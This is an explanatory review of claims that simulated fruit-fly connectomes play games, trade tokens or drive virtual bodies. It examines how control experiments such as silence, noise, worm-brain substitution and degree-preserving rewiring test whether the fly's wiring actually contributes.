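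Several people also tried to make money from it by launching memecoins, cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends mostly on the popularity of a joke. *Can a trench fly be profitable?*, an anonymous promotional page, advertises a token called $FLYNCH alongside a fly that picks other tokens to trade. Conventional software gathers the facts about each token, and a connectome of 164,416 neurons supposedly makes the decision. The page is labelled "paper mode", which normally means trading with pretend money, but it also says that every trade is public. Attention alone can raise the price of a token like $FLYNCH, even if the fly trades badly.

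Press headlines often claimed more than the developers did. *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (Posch, 2026) reports that Wormuth had not yet verified how good the fly is at trading, and the "stocks" are cryptocurrencies. The Tom's Hardware headline has the neurons reading charts "for dopamine hits", but the article relays Wormuth's caveats that the project proves nothing beyond a connection between the inputs, the visual signals and the changes in synapses, and that it contains no mechanism for pain or emotion.

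For Mario, the exaggeration began with the developer. Paquette captioned the video "playing mario 64 using a fly's brain", and Tom's Hardware turned this into a model that "can also play Super Mario 64". Leong explained the collisions with walls as the insect brain attempting to make sense of a 3D space, which assumes that the picture reached it. The headline in 虎嗅网 tells readers that they really are worse at games than a digital fruit fly. The article offers little to support this beyond one developer's claim that the fly can beat some of the computer players in *Super Smash Bros.*

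## Tests of whether the brain or the added software produces the behaviour

Six months before the *Doom* fly, another simulated fly set off much the same argument. In early March 2026, the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video in which a fly crosses a virtual sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to groom when dust collects on it, then walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That percentage almost certainly comes from the tests of the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, not from the fly in the video.

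Andregg also said Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles, because the scan behind FlyWire did not include the body. He added that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories, because the model's synapses never change.

### How Eon's fly moved

Eon Systems published the technical details in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), two days after the announcement. The system joins three existing models: the brain model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Shiu now heads engineering at Eon.

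The brain model and the body alternate in steps of 15 milliseconds. If a leg touches sugar, the program stimulates taste neurons, and if virtual dust lands on the antennae, it stimulates touch neurons there. After the brain model runs for one step, the program reads a few output neurons and passes their signals to the body. More than a thousand neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, but the demonstration relies on only a handful of them, plus a motor neuron for feeding.

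| Neurons that the program reads | What they control |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turning |
| Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
| MN9 | Feeding |

These signals go to controllers, separate pieces of software that had already learned to imitate the movements of real flies, and the controllers move the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord turn the brain's signals into leg movements, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from March 2026. FlyWire doesn't include these neurons.

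Vision mattered even less. Eon calls the activity of the fly's visual neurons "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the flickering brain in the video showed this visual model. Viewers therefore weren't seeing the activity of the model that chose the fly's movements.

*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the demonstration, also raises the question of whether the sugar signal caused the walking. The hobbyist connected brain code that Eon had released to NeuroMechFly and stimulated the sugar neurons. The fly shuffled forward, apparently towards food, but the code was also stimulating P9, a neuron that makes flies walk forward, so the fly would have walked without any sugar. Eon's own account names oDN1 as the neuron for forward speed, so Eon's video may have used a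 different setup.

The author then tried to simulate grooming by calculating the positions of the front legs from the brain's signals. The fly flailed wildly. A bug could have caused this, but the result suggests that the ready-made controllers contribute a lot to a convincing video.

### Did Eon train the connection?

Deep reinforcement learning adjusts an artificial neural network by trial and error to raise a score. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used it to connect the parts of its simulation, training the networks to walk like a fly. Eon Systems instead describes the links between brain and body as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", and mentions reinforcement learning as another way to set them. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, also distinguishes the fly from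 a reinforcement-learning agent.

Both accounts could be partly right, because reinforcement learning is one way to teach a leg controller to imitate recorded movements. In that case, the training determined how the legs move, but not when the brain signals the fly to start walking. If Eon also trained the link between the brain and the controllers, the training could have compensated for almost anything wrong with the brain model. Eon's account is probably more reliable because it is first-hand and more specific, but the company did not release the full code, which would show how the training was done.

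Srinivas Turaga of Janelia, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Without the specifics, he said, nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed. "I think it's fair to say that this is not a full blown copy," he replied, and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

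*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes an even simpler replacement for the brain: a script that grooms if there is dust, feeds if there is sugar, and otherwise walks forward. The video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their simulated fly doing a similar task without a connectome.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington gave a simulated fly the brain of a worm. They used the connectome of *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and no legs. The group started the project in December 2025 and rushed out a preprint about two weeks after Eon's announcement. The journal eLife published it with reviews on 17 August 2026.

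The system works as follows.

1. The simulated fly body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of the legs and body and how fast they are changing.
2. A fixed random rule mixes these 148 readings and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A neuron that detects a chemical in a living worm might therefore receive a jumble of the fly's leg angles.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's connectome. The synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and nothing in the connectome learns.
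4. An artificial neural network, the decoder, reads the worm's motor neurons and sets the turning force at 42 points in the fly's six legs.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the decoder until the legs move like those of real flies.

The resulting creature walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. The worm's neurons also showed regular rhythms, because signals from the stepping legs were driving them. A viewer who saw those rhythms plotted beside the video could easily mistake them for evidence that the brain was producing the walk.

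Brunton and colleagues call the model "scientifically meaningless". A worm moves by wiggling, and its motor neurons have no connection to a fly's legs except the one the decoder learned. They conclude that reinforcement learning can fit realistic behaviour even when the biology is plainly wrong, and that a model with an accurate brain and an accurate body is still meaningless if the link between them is unrealistic.

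They explain the result by comparing it to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a complicated network unchanged and train only the part that reads its activity. The network just has to turn its inputs into varied enough activity. If that is all the worm's brain did, a randomly connected network should do equally well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory similarly told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons hold enough patterns for deep learning to turn into realistic behaviour.

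### What the reviewers doubted

The eLife editors judged the evidence for the main claim "solid" but asked for more analysis. The most important gap is that Brunton and colleagues never tested a random network. One reviewer asked them to try one, shuffle the worm's connections, or substitute some other simple system. Until someone tests one, it is only a plausible prediction that a random network would work equally well.

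The other two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically. The worm's connectome might be good at producing rhythms, and the decoder might have used them. If so, the model would still be a poor copy of a fly, but its success would be partly due to biology. A brain that walks well might also fail at tasks that don't require rhythm, such as navigating by sight. The random network would also help test whether the worm connectome's rhythms matter, since it should do worse if they do.

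I think a different replacement would be even more revealing: no network at all, with the 148 readings going straight to the decoder. 

To move the legs, the decoder needs their positions, and the worm's neurons may do little more than relay that information in scrambled form.

The sphinx isn't a replica of Eon's fly. One reviewer noted that Eon had published too little to copy, so Brunton and colleagues chose their own task, body model and training method. Their decoder learned to control every leg joint, whereas Eon describes a few hand-made links to controllers that could already walk. Despite these differences, lifelike walking doesn't establish that a brain model is good, because a single counterexample like the sphinx is enough to refute that inference.

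Another reviewer asked how the group would have known the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and sensible inputs, since the walking would have looked just as good.

### Why training makes brains interchangeable

An invented example shows what a trained output mapping can do. A simulated brain has two output neurons, and the player should turn towards any monster that appears. The table gives the number of spikes from each neuron.

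| | Monster on the left | Monster on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Original brain | 4 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Replacement network | 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 |

A hand-written rule might turn the player left if the first neuron fires more than the second, and right otherwise. This rule works with the original brain but turns the player the wrong way in both cases with the replacement brain.

A trained rule could instead calculate $a s_1 + b s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the spike counts, and turn left if the result is positive. With the original brain, training might produce $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.6$, which give +1 for a monster on the left and −1 for one on the right. With the replacement, the same weights give −0.8 and +0.6, so the player turns the wrong way both times. But repeating the training from scratch with the replacement in place can produce $a = -0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, which give +1 and −1 again,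 so the player makes no mistakes.

The replacement only has to respond differently to the two situations. Similarly, in a larger problem, some set of weights gives the right answer in every situation if the network has as many neurons with sufficiently different responses as there are situations. About 200 such neurons would be enough for the roughly 200 situations in *FlyJack*.

Silence and noise are much worse replacements. Silence gives a sum of zero whatever the weights are, and noise has no relation to the monsters, so retraining can't improve either. A brain that beats both is passing on information about the game, but the replacement network in the table would do that too.

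### Living neurons that played *Doom*

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, faced the same problem with real cells. In February 2026, it posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom* on a device called the CL1. The independent researcher Sean Cole built the *Doom* system for a hackathon. The CL1 stimulates neurons and records their spikes through a grid of 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026). Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains that the cells received a predictable signal after good moves and random noise after bad ones, on the theory that neurons change to make their input more predictable.

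A software encoder uses the game's picture and the distances to walls to set which electrodes stimulate the cells, how strongly and how often. A software decoder turns the resulting spikes into actions. Both are trainable, so either could learn to play the game.

In *doom-neuron*, Cole addresses the suspicion that the decoder, rather than the CL1, does the learning. The version in the video scores each action with a weighted sum of the spike counts, as *FlyJack* does, and has no constant term that could favour an action regardless of the spikes. Cole compared the real spikes with random spikes and with no spikes, found "zero learning" in the latter two cases, and concluded that the CL1 does the learning.

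With no spikes, every score is zero whatever the weights are, so the decoder can't learn, no matter how useful the cells are. This control confirms only that the decoder gets no information about the game except through the spikes. The failure with random spikes shows only that the real ones carry useful information.

But the encoder could have put that information there. It might learn to stimulate one group of electrodes when the player should turn left and another when it should turn right. The cells near those electrodes would fire, and the decoder would translate their spikes into turns. The system would fail without the cells, even though they would only be relaying the encoder's choice.

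Cole replies that the cells change with experience, and that rewards kept improving after he froze the encoder. Freezing the encoder makes the test better, but the decoder keeps learning by default, and Cole does not mention freezing it. To show that the cells learn, an experiment would have to freeze both, then compare cells that receive the normal feedback with cells that receive feedback unrelated to their play.

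Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, pointed to Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it begins to determine the actions itself. In Cole's notes, the warning is about an optional, more flexible decoder, not the simple one in the video.

### The same pattern without any cells

A few days later, Buntz reran Cole's program with no living neurons attached (*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, 2026). Most of the runs (451) used a rented graphics card and 15 random starting points. The lowest possible reward was −1,000, and Buntz counted any run above −600 as a breakthrough.

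| Signal to the decoder | Runs above −600 | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| None | 8% | −380 |

The player never killed anything in any version. Results also varied a lot between starting points, and some starting points produced no improvement with any signal, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 451 runs.

Buntz takes the gap as a sign that the decoder isn't playing alone, but acknowledges that a test without cells can't show that living neurons learn. The result also weakens Cole's argument. The intact signal beat noise and silence without any cells, so the same pattern in the real experiment can't by itself show that cells learned. It is also unclear what the intact signal contained, since Cole describes the artificial spikes from the company's development kit as random.

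In May, Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute reported a stricter experiment in *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026). Cultured neurons steered through a grid of 36 squares towards food. They received a signal for whether the smell was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed during each learning phase, so neither could improve with practice.

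The group tried 1,296 ways of encoding the signal and found 12 that consistently showed learning. With so many attempts, a few will look good by luck, which is presumably one reason the group retested a shortlist of 64 with four repetitions each. The 12 also beat a standard learning algorithm given the same amount of practice, but this was fairly easy to do because such algorithms usually need far more than the 150 moves of the longest trials. Still, keeping the software on both sides fixed addresses the main weakness of the *Doom* experiment.

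### The brain-replacement test

All these cases call for the same experiment, in which only the brain is replaced. What it can show depends on the replacement.

| Replacement | If the score stays the same | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The software can play by itself | The software needs activity of some kind |
| Noise at the same average rate | What the spikes convey about the game doesn't matter | The spikes may carry useful information |
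| Spikes from an earlier round | The brain's response to the present game doesn't matter | That response helps |
| A direct link from input to output | The brain adds nothing to what it receives | The brain's processing helps |
| Another network of similar size | Many networks would do | Something about this one helps |

Recorded spikes are often a fairer comparison than artificial noise because they keep all the original brain's rhythms and bursts and lack only the connection to what is happening on the screen. The "other network" can also be a scrambled version of the fly's own, which tests more specifically whether the wiring matters.

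If the output mapping is trained, the tester has to retrain it for each replacement for the brain, with the same amount of practice. Otherwise the replacement uses weights trained for the original brain and will probably perform worse for that reason alone, as in the invented example.

The first three comparisons work the same way with a hand-written mapping and need no retraining. The warning about lifelike movement also applies, but for a different reason. Eon's controllers could already walk before anyone connected a brain to them, whereas the sphinx's decoder learned to walk during the experiment.

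A hand-written mapping cannot adapt to a random network, which would have to make the right neurons fire at the right moments by luck. The claim that almost any network would do therefore does not apply to this kind of mapping. If the rule is that DNa02 on the left turns the fly left, and the fly's brain steers towards food where random networks don't, the brain model has contributed something that the software did not. Experiments on living flies have already linked DNa02 to turning, so this rule is less arbitrary than most.

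Developers usually revise such a rule after writing it, and revising it until the video looks good is training by hand. A fair test would give the replacement network the same amount of adjustment, or use situations that the developer never saw while adjusting the rule.

The controllers supply the gait of Eon's fly, so Turaga's objection applies to the gait whichever account of the training is right. It applies to the fly's choices, such as when to turn, only if Eon trained the link to the brain. The if-dust-then-groom script is a problem in either case, because it amounts to a direct link from input to output. Carboncopies Foundation suspects that the sandpit was so simple that the fly had only one correct action at each moment. A harder environment, such as one with dust and food at the same time, would give a brain model a chance to do better than the script.

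For *Doom*, the most useful replacement is a recording of the network's spikes from an earlier round. If the picture stops in the medulla, the player should survive about as long with the recording as with the live simulation, apart from any benefit from the damage signal. A recording could score well on the *Beat Saber* fly's one track, so the tester should instead retrain the program with a random network and see whether it learns the track equally well.

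A simulated brain that outperforms every replacement might still get its results in a way that no real fly does. Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a model should be judged by how well it matches a living brain's internal activity, not by whether it finishes tasks. It suggests checking, for example, whether the simulated fly's compass behaves like a real one. To test steering, researchers could compare DNa02's activity in the model with recordings from flies walking towards food. Eon Systems also wants more recordings of such neurons to learn how their firing rates translate into movement.

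## Tests of whether the fly's particular wiring helps

Researchers compare a simulated brain with scrambled copies of itself to test whether it matters that the brain has a fly's wiring rather than a worm's, which the digital sphinx has.

### Scrambling by swaps

The standard method picks two connections at random, a→b and c→d, and swaps their targets to give a→d and c→b. Suppose a smell neuron connects to a memory neuron, and a touch neuron connects to a leg motor neuron. After the swap, the smell neuron connects to the leg motor neuron and the touch neuron connects to the memory neuron. Each neuron keeps the same number of incoming connections (its in-degree) and outgoing connections (its out-degree), so the method is called degree-preserving rewiring. The program rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing connection or connect a neuron to itself.

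Each swap moves two connections, so after $s$ swaps per connection, a share of about $e^{-2s}$ have never moved. That share is 37% after half a swap per connection and 0.005% after five.

A purely random network with the same number of neurons and connections is a much weaker control. If the 25.6 million connections of the male connectome were scattered at random, nearly every neuron would have between 100 and 210 outgoing connections. Real neurons vary far more. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) describes a single inhibitory cell that connects to all of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells on its side of the brain. The fly's wiring might outperform a random network merely because it has such hubs, which an engineer could build into any network without mapping a fly's brain. Degree-preserving rewiring keeps the hubs but changes their partners, so any remaining advantage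 must come from something other than the hubs.

### Addition and language

The most thorough comparison on the male connectome so far involves neither flying nor games. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the whole connectome but kept only the information about which neuron connects to which. They ignored synapse counts and transmitters, and their neurons don't spike. Each neuron has an activity between −1 and 1, which changes at every step:

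$$h_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(u_t + W h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activity of all the neurons, $u_t$ is the input from the task, and $W$ holds the connection strengths, which can be nonzero only where the fly has a connection. The strengths start at random values, and training adjusts all 25.6 million of them. The input and output mappings stay fixed, so unlike the sphinx's decoder, they can't learn the task in place of the network.

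In the addition task, the network had to add two numbers whose sum was at most 100, which gives 5,151 possible problems. The network trained on 3,584 of them, and Cho and colleagues kept 792 for the final test. If 38 + 45 was in the test, 45 + 38 was not in the training set. The digits entered through randomly chosen neurons, and 101 other randomly chosen groups of neurons represented the possible answers.

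The network with the fly's wiring got an average of 92.77% of the test problems right over four training runs. Rewired networks averaged 67.93% over eight runs on three rewired graphs. They had still learned a good deal, since always giving the same answer would score about 0.5%, and their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average. The main effect of the fly's wiring was that more answers were exactly right.

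The language task began with a short series of sensations, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. The program delivered them to 2,837 sensory neurons in the fly's legs, using touch bristles for touch, taste bristles for taste, and so on. The network then read a question, such as "What did I feel?", and predicted an answer one word at a time from a vocabulary of 100 words.

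For the strict test, Cho and colleagues took a scene and the same scene in reverse order, with a correct sentence for each. The network gives each sentence a probability in each scene, and it passes only if both correct pairings get higher probabilities than both incorrect ones. The four probabilities can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of these pass, so the chance level is 4/24, or 16.67%.

Words entered and left the network through randomly placed neurons. The group tried four placements, with 192 pairs of scenes for each.

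| Placement of the word neurons | Fly wiring | Average of four rewired graphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.35% | 44.92% | 26.43 |
| 2 | 57.29% | 41.02% | 16.28 |
| 3 | 61.46% | 46.09% | 15.36 |
| 4 | 56.25% | 44.66% | 11.59 |
| Average | 61.59% | 44.17% | 17.42 |

The fly's wiring beat all four rewired graphs at every placement. On a smaller set of tests, the network's score fell from 60.94% to 19.27% when it received the sensations from a different scene, so it was using the sensations and not just guessing from the sentences.

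At placement 1, the group then compared the fly's graph with 20 rewired ones. The fly's graph came first with 71.35%, while the others ranged from 36.98% to 58.85% and averaged 46.56%. If the fly's graph were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, or 4.8%. A ranking of 21 graphs can't give stronger evidence than that, although the fly's 12.5-point lead over the runner-up is also informative.

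Cho and colleagues also tried a dense network, in which every unit connects to every other, and it scored 8.72%. Putting the four probabilities in random order would give 16.67% on average, but a network that favors one sentence whatever the scene will nearly always fail, so it can score lower than that. The dense network had about as many trained connections as the fly's but only 5,058 units, a thirty-third as many, so its low score is weak evidence about wiring, and the rewired graphs are a far better comparison.

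### Other explanations for the gap

The addition result compares the fly's connectome with only three rewired graphs. The fly's wiring was run four times, but those runs still test only one connectome, and it would rank first among the four graphs a quarter of the time by luck. However, the size of the gap makes luck an unlikely explanation. The three rewired graphs averaged between 67% and 69%, and the fly wiring's worst run (78.79%) beat the best rewired run (72.47%).

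The language result has a different weakness. Cho and colleagues developed their training settings at placement 1, where the fly's wiring has its largest lead. The fly's wiring scores 10 to 15 points lower at the other placements, while the rewired graphs score about the same everywhere. This would be expected if the settings happened to suit the fly's wiring at placement 1. The average lead at the other three placements is 14 points, which is probably a better estimate than the 25 points in the ranking.

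Scores also depend on the starting values used in training. The best rewired graph in the ranking scored 58.85%, but only 37.50% and 42.19% when the group retrained it from other starting values. The fly's graph varied less, scoring between 68.23% and 73.44% in three runs. All the language networks received the same amount of training, so the fly's graph could have scored higher because it learns faster, and the rewired graphs might catch up with more training.

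Even if the advantage is real and lasting, it may come from something much simpler than the fly's detailed wiring. In the fly, 29.9% of connections are two-way, meaning the receiving neuron also connects back to the sender, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired graphs, because a swap breaks up such pairs and rarely creates new ones. Two neurons that excite each other can keep a signal going after its source has stopped, which would help a network that has to retain information about a scene while processing a question. Rewiring also shortened the average route from a sensory neuron to an output neuron from 2.55 connections to 1.38, leaving fewer steps for processing.

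A stricter scramble would keep the number of two-way connections the same. It would swap them in pairs, so that a↔b and c↔d become a↔d and c↔b, and swap one-way connections only with each other. If networks scrambled this way scored about 62% on the language task, the number of two-way connections would explain the fly's advantage, and an engineer could get the same benefit by adding such connections to an artificial network. If they still scored about 44%, the explanation would have to be a finer pattern, such as which neurons form the pairs or how the network divides into communities. Cho and colleagues suggest tests of this kind but did not run them.

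An earlier study of a much smaller circuit, the 434 neurons of the male fly's compass, hints that two-way connections aren't always what matters. Yad and Nabila (2026) summarise it in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*. After training, the real wiring could hold a heading with a typical error of 1.7 degrees. Moving a tenth of all connections raised the error to 13.4 degrees when the moved connections were one-way, but only to 2.0 degrees when they were two-way. The same contrast appeared in a female fly, where changes in the strength of whole pathways explained it. The compass's overall advantage was also unconvincing, since it held a heading better than 24 of 30 rewirings that kept each neuron's number of connections, but tracked turns worse than all 30.

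In the addition task, at least, the cause is unlikely to be a pathway that evolved for a particular purpose. Randomly chosen neurons received the digits and gave the answers, so a circuit for escaping from a shadow, for example, could not have worked as it normally does.

### Where the advantage disappears

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, first found an apparent advantage for the fly's wiring, then made the comparison fairer one step at a time. The study trained the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues to identify which way an edge was moving. The table gives the results after five training steps. Positive numbers mean the scrambled network had a larger error or more activity than the fly's.

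| Scrambled network | Starting values | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a model already trained on the fly's wiring | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Random | The same fresh start for both | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Degree-preserving | The same fresh start for both | 0.000 | −0.011 |

The fresh start removed the advantage in error, and degree-preserving rewiring removed the remaining advantage in activity. Four more rewired graphs gave much the same result.

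This is good evidence that an unfair start can create a false advantage, but weak evidence that the fly's wiring has no real advantage, because Dhiman stopped after at most ten training steps. The correct answer for each edge was the cosine and sine of its direction. If the program averages the squared error over the two numbers, as such programs usually do, always answering "0, 0" gives an error of exactly 0.5. After five steps from a fresh start, the fly network had an error of 0.516 and the rewired networks 0.517. Neither had learned anything useful yet, so a tie is unsurprising.

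Dhiman also made only 250,000 swaps, or about 0.17 per connection, which can move at most a third of the connections. The "scrambled" visual system therefore kept most of the fly's original wiring. Cho and colleagues used five swaps per connection, which left only 0.6% of the original connections in place.

A more direct test has since shown the problem with inherited starting values. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, made a mirror image of the same visual wiring and worked out settings that let it perform nearly as well as the original. But with settings tuned for the original, the mirror image did worse than a spatially shuffled connectome in all 50 versions of the model. A comparison that gives every network the same settings can therefore rank a good network below a worse one.

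Senge found no consistent advantage from the real wiring in the smell system, and short training can't explain this because nothing is trained. The study concerns hashing, which gives each item a short code so that a computer can find similar items quickly. Smells enter the fly's brain through about 50 clusters of nerve endings called glomeruli. Their signals spread to the Kenyon cells, and the most strongly driven of these cells form the code. Computer scientists showed in 2017 that this arrangement makes a good hashing method, but they used random connections because nobody had mapped the real ones.

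Senge used the real connections from four flies, including the male, and tested how well the codes retrieved similar images, words and smells. Across 168 combinations of brain hemisphere, data and code length, the real wiring typically did 1.6% worse than rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections. It did worse in 134 combinations and beat every rewired network in only two. The small deficit for smells may not be real, since it disappeared when Senge filled in missing measurements of the glomeruli's responses instead of setting them to zero.

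In the male fly, one glomerulus reaches 473 Kenyon cells, while the average is about 195. When Senge made every glomerulus reach the same number, retrieval improved by 4 to 6%. A comparison with degree-preserving rewiring can't reveal this disadvantage because the rewired networks have the same uneven numbers. The unevenness may well be useful to a living fly, for which some smells matter more than others.

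### Walking

The adult fly's brain did better as the basis of a walking controller. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller called FlyGM from FlyWire and connected it to a simulated body. They trained it to imitate an existing conventional controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The table shows how many degrees the fly's orientation was off target.

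| Controller | Straight, slow | Straight, faster | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Conventional artificial network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

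Jin and colleagues emphasise that the error in the sharp turn was 8.29 degrees with the fly's wiring and 13.55 with the rewired network. But the fly's wiring had the benefit of synapse counts, which the rewired network didn't have. Without them its error was 11.00 degrees, which is the fairer comparison and roughly halves the gap. The fly's wiring still has the lower error in all four conditions, by 1.9 to 2.9 degrees. The table also shows that a purely random network can be a misleading comparison, since keeping the number of connections per neuron is enough to reduce the error in the sharp turn from 125 degrees to less than 14.

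FlyGM's lead is hard to credit to biology for several reasons. Training adjusted the input and output mappings and a set of numbers for every neuron. The version with synapse counts treats glutamate as excitatory, a choice that made the feeding model of Shiu and colleagues noticeably worse, yet the counts helped FlyGM. Jin and colleagues describe only one degree-preserving rewiring, which might have performed unusually badly by chance.

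*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026), a separate study on the male connectome, compared the real wiring with six kinds of rewired network, and the result depended on the measurement. On its full measure of leg activity, the real wiring scored about 0.20 and the best rewired kind, the degree-preserving network, scored 0.13. When the joint where the leg meets the body was excluded, the degree-preserving network was again the best rewired kind, but it scored 0.17 and the real wiring 0.14.

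### Fly wiring as an untrained reservoir

Some researchers use fly wiring for reservoir computing, the method Brunton's group compared the sphinx to, and leave its connections untrained. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. The network correctly classified 98% of handwritten digits in a standard test and 58% of small colour photographs in a harder one. An artificial network with fixed random connections in the middle and as many trained connections as the larva network scored 97% and 52%.

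The comparison network was not a scrambled version of the larva's wiring, so the six-point lead on photographs could come from many things, including sparse or repeated connections. Another result in the same study suggests that the exact wiring isn't essential. Yu and colleagues enlarged the network by adding neurons with random connections that followed the larva's overall statistics, and the score on photographs rose as the network grew.

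They also report 91.7% accuracy on chess puzzles. The system they used had a trained image-processing network in front of the larva's brain and a conventional search program that looked six moves ahead. Without a comparison that replaces the larva's brain with a different network, it is unclear how much the brain contributed.

Adult fly wiring may help networks cope with damage more than it improves their raw performance. In *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, McAllister, Houghton and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight tasks against random networks with the same proportion of connections. According to Cho and colleagues, who summarise the study, raw scores were broadly similar. But the fly-based networks kept their performance better when they lost neurons or when the strength of inputs and connections changed. McAllister and colleagues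 traced this robustness to the high number of neurons that connect to themselves. Here too, the benefit comes from a simple feature that could be added to other networks. Self-connections can't explain the addition and language results, because the graph used for those has only 101 of them and the rewired versions keep them all.

Reservoir studies have two further problems. First, if connections differ in strength, rewiring changes both which neurons connect and where the strong connections are. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), a study of human brain maps, found that the placement of connection strengths accounts for most of the advantage that adult connectomes have over rewired ones. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring synapse counts. Second, researchers usually rescale every network to the same overall level of feedback before testing it. Using worm wiring, Churchland,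 de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) showed in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* that this rescaling amplifies connections much more in some networks than in others, so a difference in scores may partly reflect the rescaling.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement probably comes partly from the tasks. In hashing, a signal crosses a single layer once, from glomeruli to Kenyon cells, and that part of the model has no two-way connections that could help. In the addition and language tasks, activity has many steps to circulate through the whole nervous system, and the language task requires memory. The fly's wiring helped in the tasks studied by Cho and colleagues but not in Senge's, as expected if feedback is what makes it useful.

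Training can hide or exaggerate differences between wirings. In the untrained feeding model of Shiu and colleagues, shuffling the weights nearly always silenced MN9, because its activity depended on a specific pathway from the sugar sensors. A trained network can build new pathways through whatever connections it has, which is why rewired graphs still solved two thirds of the addition problems.

Park (2026) showed in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* that the choice of scramble can decide the outcome by itself. Park let simulated animals evolve over 600 generations in a world with food, poison and predators, some with a compressed version of the FlyWire brain and others with rewired versions. The rewired animals ended up fitter. In the fly's brain, 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes directly to the neurons that command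 movement. Degree-preserving swaps raised this to about 10.6%, which gave the rewired animals a shortcut from smelling food to moving towards it.

When Park rewired only the interior of the brain and left the connections at its sensory and motor ends intact, the fly and the rewired animals did about equally well. Adding shortcuts to the fly's own brain made it fitter in all ten repetitions. So the fly's original defeat came from a side effect of the scrambling that helped in this particular world, and had little to do with the quality of the fly's circuits.

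The fly's wiring can also outperform a scrambled version and still be a poor choice for the task. *What Survives on Real Drawings* (2026) used a fly-based vision model to find walls in architectural drawings. Scrambling its connections cut the overlap between the walls it marked and the real ones from 0.483 to 0.089. But on a public set of drawings, a conventional network without the fly circuit scored 0.919, almost the same as the 0.925 scored by the fly circuit followed by a conventional network.

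### What this means for *Doom*

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the *Doom* fly and a scrambled version of it. The closest published task is probably the robot navigation in *FLYNN*, where Wang and Chen (2026) trained a network based on the fly's connectome to find its way using a camera. It did about as well as conventional networks of similar size, and unlike most of them it kept working when the camera failed. Comparisons with conventional networks can't show whether this robustness depends on the fly's particular wiring.

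The success with addition doesn't carry over to Doomfly. Cho and colleagues retrained every connection, while Doomfly keeps the synapse counts and uses the fixed neuron values of Shiu and colleagues. If Doomfly's synapses never change, it can't benefit from wiring that is good for learning.

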